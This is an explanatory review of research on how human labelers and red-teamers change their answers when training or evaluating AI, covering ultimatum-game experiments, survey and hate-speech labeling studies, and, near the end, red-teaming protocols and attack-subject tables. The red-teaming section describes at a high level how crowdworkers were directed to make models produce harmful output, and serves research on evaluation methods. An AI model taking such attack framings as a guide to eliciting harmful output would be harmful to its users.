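Most of the evidence on how people behave when they know an AI will learn from them comes from Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30 percent of the total. A common explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

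*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments on Prolific. The first has usable data from 213 people, who each played 24 rounds as the responder. Each round, they received an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10, half the time from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 randomly chosen people that their responses would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round.

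The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The extra rejections could have been an investment, since participants were promised a larger bonus in the follow-up session and might have expected to earn more there if they taught the AI to be generous.

The second experiment, with about 335 people, tested this explanation by adding a group who were told that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. This time the training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. The researchers counted $4 as fair, but it leaves the proposer with $6, so someone trying to teach equal sharing has a reason to reject it.

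The reported test statistics (t) and group sizes (n₁ and n₂) give a rough idea of how large these effects are:

difference in SDs ≈ t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

| Group, compared with people who knew of no training | Acceptance of unfair offers | Acceptance of fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: would face the AI | 0.36 SD lower | no detectable difference |
| Second experiment: would face the AI | 0.62 SD lower | 0.47 SD lower |
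| Second experiment: others would face the AI | 0.69 SD lower | 0.29 SD lower |

The first estimate has a margin of error of almost 0.3 SD in either direction, so the two experiments are compatible.

For comparison, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth asked some responders, as a favor, to raise the lowest offer they would accept, and asked others to lower it. These requests moved the two groups 0.75 SD apart, or a little under 0.4 SD per request if both worked equally well. Telling people that they were training an AI therefore had a similar or larger effect, although nobody told them which way to change. The comparison is rough because Treiman and colleagues averaged each person's choices over many rounds, which reduces noise and makes the same change in behavior larger in SDs.

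Participants gave up very little money to teach the AI. The bonus was 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. The small stakes make the result more relevant to labeling, since a labeler usually loses nothing by flagging one more output.

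### A change that outlasted the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people rejected unfair offers more often when training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

In the 2023 experiments, only the training groups saw the webcam picture, so they may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers later removed the picture and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the picture is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But even without the picture, people who know that an AI is learning from their choices also know that someone is recording those choices.

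Treiman and colleagues held a second session two or three days later and told participants that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. The researchers conclude that the behavior had become a habit.

The first session took only about five minutes, which is a short time to form a habit. Participants may have remembered how they had played and wanted to be consistent. Or they may have decided in the first session that the study was about fairness, and seen no reason in the new instructions to change their minds. Any of these explanations would be a problem for a safety team that moves labelers between projects, because labelers may keep answering as they learned to when their answers trained a model, even after being told that their answers now only measure one.

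*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports another three experiments, in which people trained an AI to act as the responder. In a follow-up session, either the same people or other participants would make proposals to the AI. This reversed the financial incentive. Someone who accepts an offer of $2, and so teaches the AI to accept it too, gets $2 now and can later offer the AI $2 and keep $8. Someone who rejects the $2 gets nothing now and may later have to offer the AI $5, because it has learned to refuse low offers.

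Treiman and colleagues take participants' rejection of unfair offers as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI, because careful thought about their earnings would have led them to accept. The rejections are good evidence that people don't train AI mainly for their own profit. They are weaker evidence that people rely on intuition, because someone who thinks carefully and values fairness more than a few cents would also reject the offers.

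### People who don't read about the training

Many people never read how a company uses their data. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) varied whether participants could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who did not know about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, short and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behavior.

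Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes their behavior only if they engage with the information. But the readers chose to read, so they may have differed from the others from the start. Suppose that a fifth of people are curious enough to read and also more fair-minded, so that they would reject unfair offers 20 percentage points more often than everyone else even without reading. The non-readers would then reject unfair offers only 4 points less often than the population as a whole. That gap is easy to miss, so the non-readers would seem to behave like uninformed people, and the readers would seem to have changed because of what they read.

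If the conclusion is right, labelers who must pass a test on their guidelines should respond like the readers. If only some labelers in a project study the background, the labels would come from two groups with different ideas of what they are doing.

### Why do people change when an AI is learning?

The simplest explanation is that people want to influence how the AI will behave. This differs from both a demand effect and social desirability bias, because someone could teach an AI sincerely without caring what the researcher wants or how the answer makes them look. It would explain why people made the effort even when only others would encounter the AI. It also fits the Twitter users who deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist and antisemitic messages in 2016. They weren't trying to please the requester or look decent, and Microsoft shut Tay down within 16 hours.

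Two results are harder to explain by a wish to protect future players. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI they trained, and the results were much the same. In the second session, people went on rejecting unfair offers when no AI was learning from them. Some participants may have assumed that the AI they trained would be used outside the study, and habit could explain the second session. Still, people seem to have responded to more than the practical consequences of their choices.

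Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. The researchers never said that the AI should learn to be fair, or how it would learn. But a reminder in every round that an offer is "used to train AI" makes the subject of the study clear, and fairness is the most obvious lesson to teach in this game. Only the training groups saw the reminder, so comparing them with the control group would not remove any demand effect it caused.

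The size of the training effect counts somewhat against demand as the explanation. When de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth openly told responders what they expected, groups told opposite expectations differed by only 0.28 SD. A hint would have to influence people more than an open statement to produce the whole training effect, unless repeating the hint 24 times makes up the difference. Treiman and colleagues mention demand characteristics only to explain why people treated AI and human partners alike. They suggest that an online study may put less pressure on participants to treat the two differently. If so, demand is also a less likely cause of the training effect.

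The third possibility is self-presentation, since people sometimes care what researchers think of them even when it doesn't affect their pay. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that participants who expected the research team to review their use of AI followed its advice less often and got more answers wrong. A person who rejects an unfair offer while training an AI looks principled to anyone who reads the record, and may also enjoy setting a good example. Removing the webcam picture weakens the desire to look principled but hardly affects the enjoyment of setting an example.

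The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In WashU's account, Kool suggested that participants may not have thought about future consequences at all and may simply have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. That could explain why the effect hardly depended on who would meet the AI, but not why people who didn't receive the training message rejected unfair offers less often. Most likely, the message draws attention to fairness, and some people then act on it for the AI's sake and others for their own.

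Whether changed answers are a problem for the requester depends on why people changed them. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive especially carefully because a self-driving car is learning from them. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, she said, a car that learned only perfect driving might be more dangerous. Similarly, a labeler might like a blunt answer about drug doses but choose a more cautious one because a model will give similar answers to millions of strangers. The choice is sincere and may be useful to a developer who is asking how a model should behave, but it is misleading if the developer assumes the labeler would rather receive the cautious answer.

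The ultimatum game may be a poor guide to the direction in which labelers would shift their answers. Nearly everyone agrees that a fair split is close to half, so people who teach an AI fairness all push it in the same direction. Harm has no such obvious standard, so some labelers might teach a model to refuse more, while others, tired of being lectured by chatbots, might teach it to refuse less. But if most labelers think of AI safety as caution, they would share a bias toward teaching the model to refuse more.

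### Does it matter who asks?

In face-to-face and telephone surveys, an interviewer's race or gender can affect the answers. Online, respondents usually see only the researcher's name on a consent form. In *Investigator Characteristics and Respondent Behavior in Online Surveys*, White, Strezhnev and colleagues (2018) tested whether the name alone affects answers. On MTurk, they varied the name in the advertisement and on the consent page to suggest a black or white, male or female researcher. They detected no difference in how people answered.

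In *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, Leeper and Thorson (2020) presented the same kind of survey as the work of either a university or a marketing firm. They found no evidence that the sponsor affected careless answers, demand effects or socially desirable answers, or that respondents' experience with online surveys made a difference.

These results suggest that names and logos have little effect on answers, but they don't show that labelers ignore who is asking. A respondent who sees that a university or a marketing firm is running a political survey learns little about which answers it would like. An AI company gives stronger hints, because labelers may know that it advertises its models as safe, or have read complaints that its chatbot refuses too much. Blair, Coppock and Moor expect bias only when people think that the audience prefers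 a particular answer and that giving a different one will harm them in some way. Names and logos in a short survey probably meet neither condition.

In one experiment on the US census, some respondents had reason to fear the audience for their answers. In *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking About Citizenship on the U.S. Census*, Baum, Dietrich and colleagues gave 9,035 people an online copy of the short census form in October 2018, when the Trump administration was planning to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The researchers randomly chose half of the respondents to answer the citizenship question for each member of their household.

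People who got the question skipped 3.2 percentage points more of the questions that came after it. They also identified 31 percent of their household members as Hispanic, compared with 35 percent in the other group. Among Hispanic respondents born in Mexico or Central America, the increase in skipped questions was 11 points. Among those born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, who are mostly citizens, it was about 2 points and could have been chance. This pattern suggests that people feared what the government might do with their answers. A general dislike of personal questions would explain it less well.

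The citizenship question changed the content of the form, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who is asking. A second, independent randomization comes closer because it varied only a note on the consent form. Half of the respondents saw the note, which said that the researchers would share their responses with the Census Bureau. They skipped significantly more of the first four questions, but not significantly more of the later ones. Naming a powerful recipient therefore made people withhold some answers, which is different from giving answers the recipient would like. The note may also have led the most worried people to refuse consent, in which case the remaining respondents would understate its effect. Baum and colleagues say their hypotheses about the note were difficult to test with the version of the survey that the survey company approved.

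The experiment shows that an early question can change people's later answers by reminding them how those answers might be used. Labelers seldom have to fear that a harm rating will get their family deported, but starting a labeling project with questions about religion or nationality could affect their ratings in a similar way, especially if they think the requester will use these details to judge their work.

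### What the labels are for

A requester can also tell labelers why the work matters. In *Breaking monotony with meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired about 2,500 MTurk workers to label medical images. They told one group that it was marking tumor cells to help medical researchers, gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that its labels would be thrown away. Knowing the medical purpose made people more likely to take the job and led them to label more images, without significantly changing the quality. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labeled as many images as the group given no explanation, but their labels were worse.

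This experiment is a better match for safety annotation than a survey about politics, because the workers were paid labelers who didn't know they were being studied. It suggests that people do less work when a project's purpose is hidden, since they do more when they think the work is useful. But labeling tumor cells in an image has a correct answer, and a worker who cares about medicine will try to find it. A labeler can't determine how harmful a borderline answer is just by caring about AI safety, so a message about the project's purpose could push harm ratings up or down as well as change how hard labelers work.

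A simple decision rule shows how this could happen without any wish to please or to look good. Suppose a labeler thinks that an output is harmful with probability p. Flagging a harmless output has a cost F, and missing a harmful one has a cost M. It then makes sense to flag the output if

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm seem equally bad, the labeler flags every output that is more likely harmful than not. Now suppose the instructions explain that the labels will protect children, and the labeler decides that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging falls from a 50 percent chance of harm to 25 percent, so the labeler now flags some outputs they consider probably harmless. Their view of each output and the written definition of harm haven't changed. Telling labelers that the model annoys users with needless refusals would have the opposite effect,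 because it would make false alarms seem worse.

A stated purpose can also change who takes part. Suppose half of the labelers are safety-minded and flag 40 percent of outputs, while the other half flag 30 percent, so the overall rate is 35 percent. If an advertisement about protecting the public from dangerous AI raises the share of safety-minded labelers to 70 percent, the overall rate rises to 37 percent even though nobody has changed an answer. Telling the labelers afterwards to ignore the advertisement would not remove this selection effect.

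Some studies recruit people with suggestive questions. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 16,299 judgments from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries to find out whose views existing datasets and models reflect. It advertised a task on whether certain actions are socially acceptable as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" and the other task as "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech? Let's find out!" Volunteers received no money. Instead, after every item they saw how an AI and other people from their country had answered, and at the end they learned how often they had agreed with each.

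The first line suggests that the AI's morals may be hard to live with, which could attract skeptics or encourage people to look for disagreement. The second presents labeling as a comparison with the AI. The answers shown after each item are probably a stronger cue than either line, because volunteers can learn from them how the AI and their compatriots tend to answer. Volunteers can't change an answer they have already given, but their next one may be closer to the group's or further from the AI's.

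Everyone saw the same advertisement for a given task, so the study can't show whether the wording changed any answers. However, a uniform shift in the ratings wouldn't affect the main results, because Santy and colleagues measured agreement with correlations. For example, the ratings of people living in English-speaking countries had a correlation of 0.76 with the original labels for social acceptability, and that figure would be the same if everyone had rated every action half a point more harshly. If a safety team used the same ratings to estimate what share of actions people find unacceptable, such a shift could distort the estimate.

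Santy and colleagues kept the instructions and rating scales close to the originals, but their volunteers differed from the original labelers in nationality and age, and they came to learn about themselves and compare their views with an AI's. Part of any disagreement between the two sets of labels may therefore come from what people thought the task was for.

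## Do people judge harm differently when the judgment reflects on them?

People shift their answers to moral dilemmas by almost half a standard deviation when a particular answer would make them look good to an imagined audience. Paid labelers also respond to social cues. They called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the author was probably Black, and they labeled images less accurately when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. But the experiments on harm labels don't separate the wish to look good from other reasons for changing an answer.

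### Looking warm or looking competent

Psychologists often study moral judgment with dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) found that people know they will seem warmer but less competent if they refuse to cause the harm than if they accept it.

Participants expected refusing to raise their warmth ratings more than it lowered their competence ratings. *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (Rom, 2017), the dissertation that contains the same experiments, reports that participants in one of them expected others to rate their warmth at 5.0 on average if they had refused and 3.5 if they had accepted. They expected average competence ratings of 4.5 if they had refused and 4.8 if they had accepted. A person who doesn't know what the audience values therefore has more to gain by refusing.

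Three further experiments tested whether people adjust their answers accordingly. In the first, 120 people at a German university read that the study compared either the logical reasoning or the emotional competency of students in different degree programs. In the second, 200 MTurk workers imagined interviewing for a job as a military physician. The job description stressed either ambition and independence or sensitivity to patients. In the third, 200 MTurk workers imagined interviewing for a fellowship they badly wanted, from a foundation that valued either skill and ambition or good nature and helpfulness. Participants rated how acceptable the harm was from 1 to 7.

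| Setting | Answer | Competence valued | Warmth valued | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of students' abilities | Own | 4.74 | 4.06 | 0.46 |
| Imagined job interview | Own | 4.36 | 3.21 | 0.45 |
| Imagined fellowship interview | In front of the interviewers | 5.40 | 4.37 | 0.45 |
| Imagined fellowship interview | Private | 5.16 | 5.28 | −0.05 |

The differences in SDs are calculated from the means and spreads that Rom reports. For the first experiment, the dissertation also gives an effect of 1.70 SD, which doesn't match its own figures.

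The results of the first two experiments may have another explanation, which is that reading about logic or about caring for patients changed how people thought about the dilemma. In the fellowship experiment, however, the foundation's values hardly affected what people said they would answer privately. Their public answers were 0.9 points below their private ones when the foundation valued warmth, and 0.2 points above them when it valued competence. People therefore adjusted their answers mostly toward refusing harm, although this result comes from a single dilemma.

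The interview experiments had no real audience, so they measured what people thought they would say. Even the "private" answers went to the researchers. Participants were also asked for the expected, private and public answers in quick succession, so they could have guessed what the study was about. Guessing the hypothesis could have produced some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since knowing a hypothesis has usually shifted people's responses by about 0.1 SD or less.

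### What observers conclude

People have some reason to worry about how their moral judgments make them look. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed MTurk workers how other people had answered a dilemma about pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five workers. Participants rated the person who refused to push about 1.1 SD higher on both morality and trustworthiness than the person who chose to push.

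The preference also affected how much money people entrusted to a partner. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. When 144 participants played for real money, those whose partner had refused to sacrifice the stranger sent 59 percent of it, and those whose partner had accepted the sacrifice sent 40 percent. Each participant dealt with only one partner, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were comparing. The gap was almost as large as in an earlier hypothetical game in which everyone saw both partners (63 and 40 percent), so demand effects probably explain little of it.

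Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves trusted partners who refused about as much as partners who accepted the sacrifice. The gap in the hypothetical game was smaller, 67 against 56 percent, when the sacrifice involved opening a trapdoor instead of pushing someone. People who accepted the sacrifice seemed less immoral if they said the decision had been very difficult. FORRT's replication database entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, records one repetition of the study, which confirmed the main result. Later research found limits to the advantage of refusing on principle, as the title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* indicates.

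Labeling a chatbot's answer can involve a much less dramatic version of the choice of whether to push someone off a bridge. An answer that explains which cleaning products form a toxic gas accepts a small risk of misuse in order to prevent accidents. If reviewers think like most of these observers, a labeler who approves it may look colder than one who prefers a refusal. But a requester who complains about needless refusals might admire the labeler's good sense. Labelers' wish to look good can therefore push harm labels in either direction, and a project's description of its ideal labeler could influence which one.

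### A cue about who wrote the tweet

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people labeling tweets for harm received a socially sensitive fact about each tweet's author. The goal was to reduce errors on tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless. A classifier trained on existing labels flagged 46 percent of the tweets in this dialect that human labelers had considered inoffensive, compared with 9 percent for tweets in white-aligned English.

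Sap and colleagues had MTurk workers label 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweets. Another 143 also saw which dialect an AI system thought each tweet was in, and 81 saw the author's likely race, which the system had inferred from the dialect. Both cues lowered the ratings of tweets in African American English:

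| Cue | Could offend anyone: yes | Could offend anyone: maybe | Offends you: yes | Offends you: maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 25.1% | 26.9% | 12.5% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 12.8% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

If perceived offensiveness is normally distributed, the cues lowered answers about offending anyone by 0.25 and 0.33 SD. These shifts are about half the average gap that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found between participants asked, as a favor, to respond higher and those asked to respond lower.

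The workers may have understood the tweets better. A word can be an insult from one speaker and a greeting from another, so the lower rates may be more accurate. But Sap and colleagues also note that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the workers' answers. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have felt that calling a Black author's tweet offensive would look bad.

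Workers may also have been complying with the instructions, which for both cues stated that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The examples shown with the race cue included tweets of this kind marked as not toxic. The same instructions warned workers that they might get less work in future if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". If the control group saw this warning too, it can't explain the difference by itself, but it gave the workers who saw a cue a reason to comply. Such compliance is a problem only if the requester presents the labels as the workers' own opinions.

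The answers are weak evidence that better understanding isn't the whole explanation. Both cues carried nearly the same information, yet only the race cue significantly lowered the share of tweets that workers found offensive themselves. The share they said could offend anyone fell at least as much, even though learning that Black speakers find a word harmless doesn't much reduce the chance that somebody else will object to it. However, the workers may have taken "anyone" to mean a reasonable reader, and different people saw the two cues.

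Having people rate plainly insulting tweets could help separate the explanations. Better understanding should hardly change the ratings of these tweets, whereas fear of seeming prejudiced should lower them too. Leaving out the sentence about harmless words would show how much of the effect depends on that hint.

### Making labelers think about their own identity

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed's *Activating the Annotator* (2026) drew labelers' attention to their own backgrounds instead. On Prolific, 104 people each rated ten short posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point harm scale. The 44 people in the control group described their personal connection to the topic only after labeling. Before labeling, the other 60 described their connection, read about a local conflict and answered a language model's questions about their lives. The model then wrote a first-person account of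 each person's experience, which they could consult while labeling.

Harm ratings averaged 3.12 in this group and 2.78 in the control group. In this group, 17.3 percent of ratings were "clearly harmful" and 17.3 percent were "not harmful", compared with 9.5 percent and 23.2 percent in the control group. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the disclosure's timing, because the story, the interview and the written account changed along with it.

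Munir and colleagues deliberately chose posts that were hard to judge. The posts contained no slurs or threats, and people with experience of the targeted group were likely to understand them differently from other people. One read, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound on the effect for ordinary hate speech.

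They acknowledge that a demand characteristic could explain the higher ratings. A long interview about one's background, followed by posts about immigrants or religious minorities, suggests to people that the researchers expect them to notice harm. Their main evidence against this explanation is that people who had the interview disagreed more with one another. The entropy of the labels averaged 2.05 bits after the interview and 1.88 bits without it. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone chooses the same rating and 2.32 bits if the five ratings are equally common.

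But demand can also increase disagreement. Suppose everyone would naturally rate a post 3, but half of them notice the hint and choose 4. The entropy of the ratings rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the hint only raised ratings.

The results by topic are more informative. On the gender posts, the average rating was nearly the same without the interview (2.94) as with it (2.88), but the ratings varied more with it. A general wish to report more harm would not easily explain that pattern. On the religion posts, the average rose from 2.53 without the interview to 3.33 with it, while the spread changed little, as one would expect if people were following a hint. Each comparison included only 12 people per group and a handful of posts, so neither is conclusive.

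Every participant also had to explain each rating in at least 50 words and say whether their identity or experience had affected it. In a sample of 24 participants, 51 percent of the explanations written after the interview appealed to the labeler's own experience, group or knowledge of similar rhetoric, compared with 21 percent in the control group. Two of the 12 interviewed participants in this sample ended all ten explanations with the same sentence, which looks more like an attempt to please the researchers than reflection. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use such a procedure to manufacture the labels they want.

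### When an evaluator can see the method

There is no agreed correct answer about what is offensive, so these experiments can't show whether the labels got better or worse. Labels for pictures can be checked for accuracy, and two experiments by the economist David Almog show that concern about how others see them can make people label pictures less accurately.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 people on Prolific sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "clock". After each answer they saw an AI's suggestion, which they knew to be right 85 percent of the time, and could switch to it. A $5 bonus depended only on whether one randomly chosen final answer was correct. Everyone expected to learn the result in a short video call, and half also expected the caller to review how often they had switched.

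The people who expected a review switched to the AI's answer in about 39.5 percent of rounds, compared with 44 percent for the others. Their accuracy was also lower, at 78.2 percent compared with 80.9 percent. They reduced their chance of a bonus to look less dependent on AI to a stranger. In an exploratory analysis, the effect appeared only among participants who weren't white. If that result replicates, image concerns could distort some groups' labels more than others'.

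Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, repeated the task with 450 experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork, who thought they were doing an ordinary labeling job. A personnel specialist would help decide who was invited back at double pay. For some workers the specialist saw only their accuracy, and for others also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers switched in 30.5 percent of cases when their switching was hidden and 26.2 percent when it was visible, and their accuracy was 79.1 and 76.4 percent respectively. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be in the same task. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good work record didn't help.

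Almog uses a simple model to explain the loss. Let p be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, the worker should switch whenever p is at most κ. If the evaluator also dislikes reliance on AI, the worker who wants the best evaluation switches only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. When Almog later had rehired workers evaluate one another, three extra switches cost slightly more than one wrong answer, which puts λ at about a third. With κ at 0.85, the threshold falls to about 0.52. A worker who is 60 percent sure of an answer would then keep it to impress the evaluator, although the AI is more likely to be right.

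The evaluators in that exercise earned more if they ended up with an accurate partner, so they had no financial reason to penalize AI use, but they did anyway. The workers' fear was therefore realistic. For the same reason, telling labelers that only quality counts may not reassure those who suspect that a reviewer prefers cautious answers.

### Reputation and quality control

The usual methods for excluding careless labelers also give honest ones a reason to provide the expected answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling and concluded that workers with insecure incomes prioritize complying with the requester over giving their honest opinions, because they want to avoid penalties. This conclusion is an interpretation of the literature and does not show how often workers do this or how much it changes harm ratings.

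Approval ratings create the most general pressure. MTurk requesters commonly admit only workers who have completed at least 1,000 tasks with at least 98 percent approved, which allows 20 rejections per 1,000 tasks. Workers who can't tell which labels might lead to a rejection may find it safest to guess what the requester thinks. But the threat of rejection may be weaker than it looks. According to *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, many requesters avoid rejecting work because they fear bad reviews from workers. Several people in that study who met the usual requirements had labeled posts without reading them.

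The researchers responded by calculating how often each worker agreed with the majority of the seven other people who labeled the same post. They removed the labels of workers who agreed less than 25 percent of the time, and later admitted only those who agreed at least 50 percent of the time. This is a reasonable way to catch random answers when most posts have a clear label, but it could exclude sincere people from a project about harm. Suppose 65 percent of people consider each of a set of borderline outputs harmful, and one labeler considers none of them harmful. The majority of seven others will say "harmful" 80 percent of the time, so this labeler will agree with it on only 20 percent of the outputs, and the researchers would classify the labeler as malicious under the same rule.

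Such a rule changes who does the labeling. It changes what individuals say only if they know or suspect that it exists. A bonus for agreement makes it explicit. If a labeler earns b for matching the majority and believes that the majority will flag an output with probability q, flagging it instead of passing it changes the expected pay by

b × q − b × (1 − q) = b(2q − 1)

With a bonus of 5 cents and q at 0.8, a labeler gains 3 cents on average by flagging an output they consider harmless. The bonus does no damage if labelers expect others to share their opinion. But if they all think the others are more cautious than they are, they will all flag the output, collect the bonus and take the result as proof that they were right about the others.

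Some requesters mix in hidden test items, whose answers they have already decided, and drop labelers who get too many wrong. Since labelers don't know which items are tests, they have a reason to apply the requester's standard to everything. This matters little if the test items are clear, such as a request for help with child trafficking. But if the items are borderline, labelers have to agree with the requester's opinion to keep their jobs.

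There is some experimental evidence on how giving reasons affects moral judgments, though not from labelers. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. If this carries over to labeling, requiring written reasons would lead labelers to give more weight to rules such as "don't explain how to make poison" but no more weight to the accidents an explanation might prevent. Labelers may also find a refusal easier to defend to a reviewer. However, Rom and Conway found in their last experiment that a suitable explanation can improve how others see the trait that an answer makes look weak, so a labeler who gets to explain an unpopular choice may be more willing to make it.

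These pressures remain plausible inferences, because neither the Reddit study nor the larger labeling project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports testing whether its controls changed the opinions people gave. The labeling project asked for written reasons for 28 percent of its preference labels and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. It audited the written reasons for poor effort, copied text and suspected AI use, which are better grounds for removing someone than an unusual opinion. *Activating the Annotator* can't show whether such controls change opinions either, because it required written reasons and an approval rate of at least 95 percent in both groups.

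### When accountability improves judgment

Labelers do need some reason to be careful. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment with medical images, workers who thought nobody would use their labels did worse work. The information an evaluator sees also matters. In Almog's experiment on Upwork, workers whose evaluator saw only their accuracy did better than those whose evaluator also saw how they had reached their answers. Every worker expected to be evaluated, so the experiment doesn't show whether workers do better with evaluation than without it.

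Together with the dilemma experiments, this suggests that accountability is most likely to help when labelers can impress a reviewer only by labeling correctly. The reviewer must be able to recognize a correct label, and labelers must not know of some other answer or habit that the reviewer would admire. Prescriptive guidelines can come close to meeting these conditions, because a reviewer can check a label against the written rule. When the guidelines ask for the labeler's own view of harm, a reviewer cannot mark an honest opinion as wrong. Reviewers can still check whether the labeler read the output, and labelers can be frank if they trust that they will be judged only on that.

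## How do instructions, pay and self-image shape what red-teamers find?

Red-teamers know what the requester wants because the requester openly asks for harmful output. The wish to please, which can distort the independent judgments labelers are supposed to make, is part of a red-teamer's job. It becomes a problem when the instructions steer red-teamers toward some kinds of failure and away from others, or when red-teamers who want to succeed also decide whether they have. Most of the evidence comes from published protocols and interviews with red-teamers rather than controlled experiments, so it is more useful for identifying possible distortions than for measuring them.

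### Open and specific instructions

Two papers describe how Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) gives the task's title as "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) analyzes almost 39,000 attacks by 324 US workers, whose goal was to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things".

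The workers saw a few example topics but could try anything they liked. The instructions asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and write down a plan before starting. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the worker continued with the more harmful one. After about four turns, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

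*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a protocol that Google DeepMind tried out in January 2024, gave attackers much more specific instructions. A template generated new instructions for each conversation. They specified a written safety rule that the attacker should make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group. Attackers still chose the topic. In total, 225 people held 8,360 conversations.

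| | Anthropic, 2022 | STAR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant say bad things | Make the chatbot break a particular rule |
| Choice of subject | Attacker decides | Requester sets the rule and any target group |
| Meaning of harm | Attacker decides | Written safety rule |
| Pay | Per five conversations on MTurk, hourly on Upwork | By time |
| Main human judge of success | The attacker | Two other people, plus a third if they clearly disagree |
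| Agreement among judges | 0.32 to 0.55 (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.47 to 0.50 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

On both agreement measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but STAR's written rules didn't remove most of the disagreement. The models in these studies are long out of date, so the results are useful here mainly as evidence about the people who took part.

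### People find what they are looking for

To see how instructions affect coverage, Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples from four collections of conversations by subject. Besides STAR and Anthropic's data, they used a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. These are the shares of each sample for six of the 20 subjects, calculated from their counts:

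| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |

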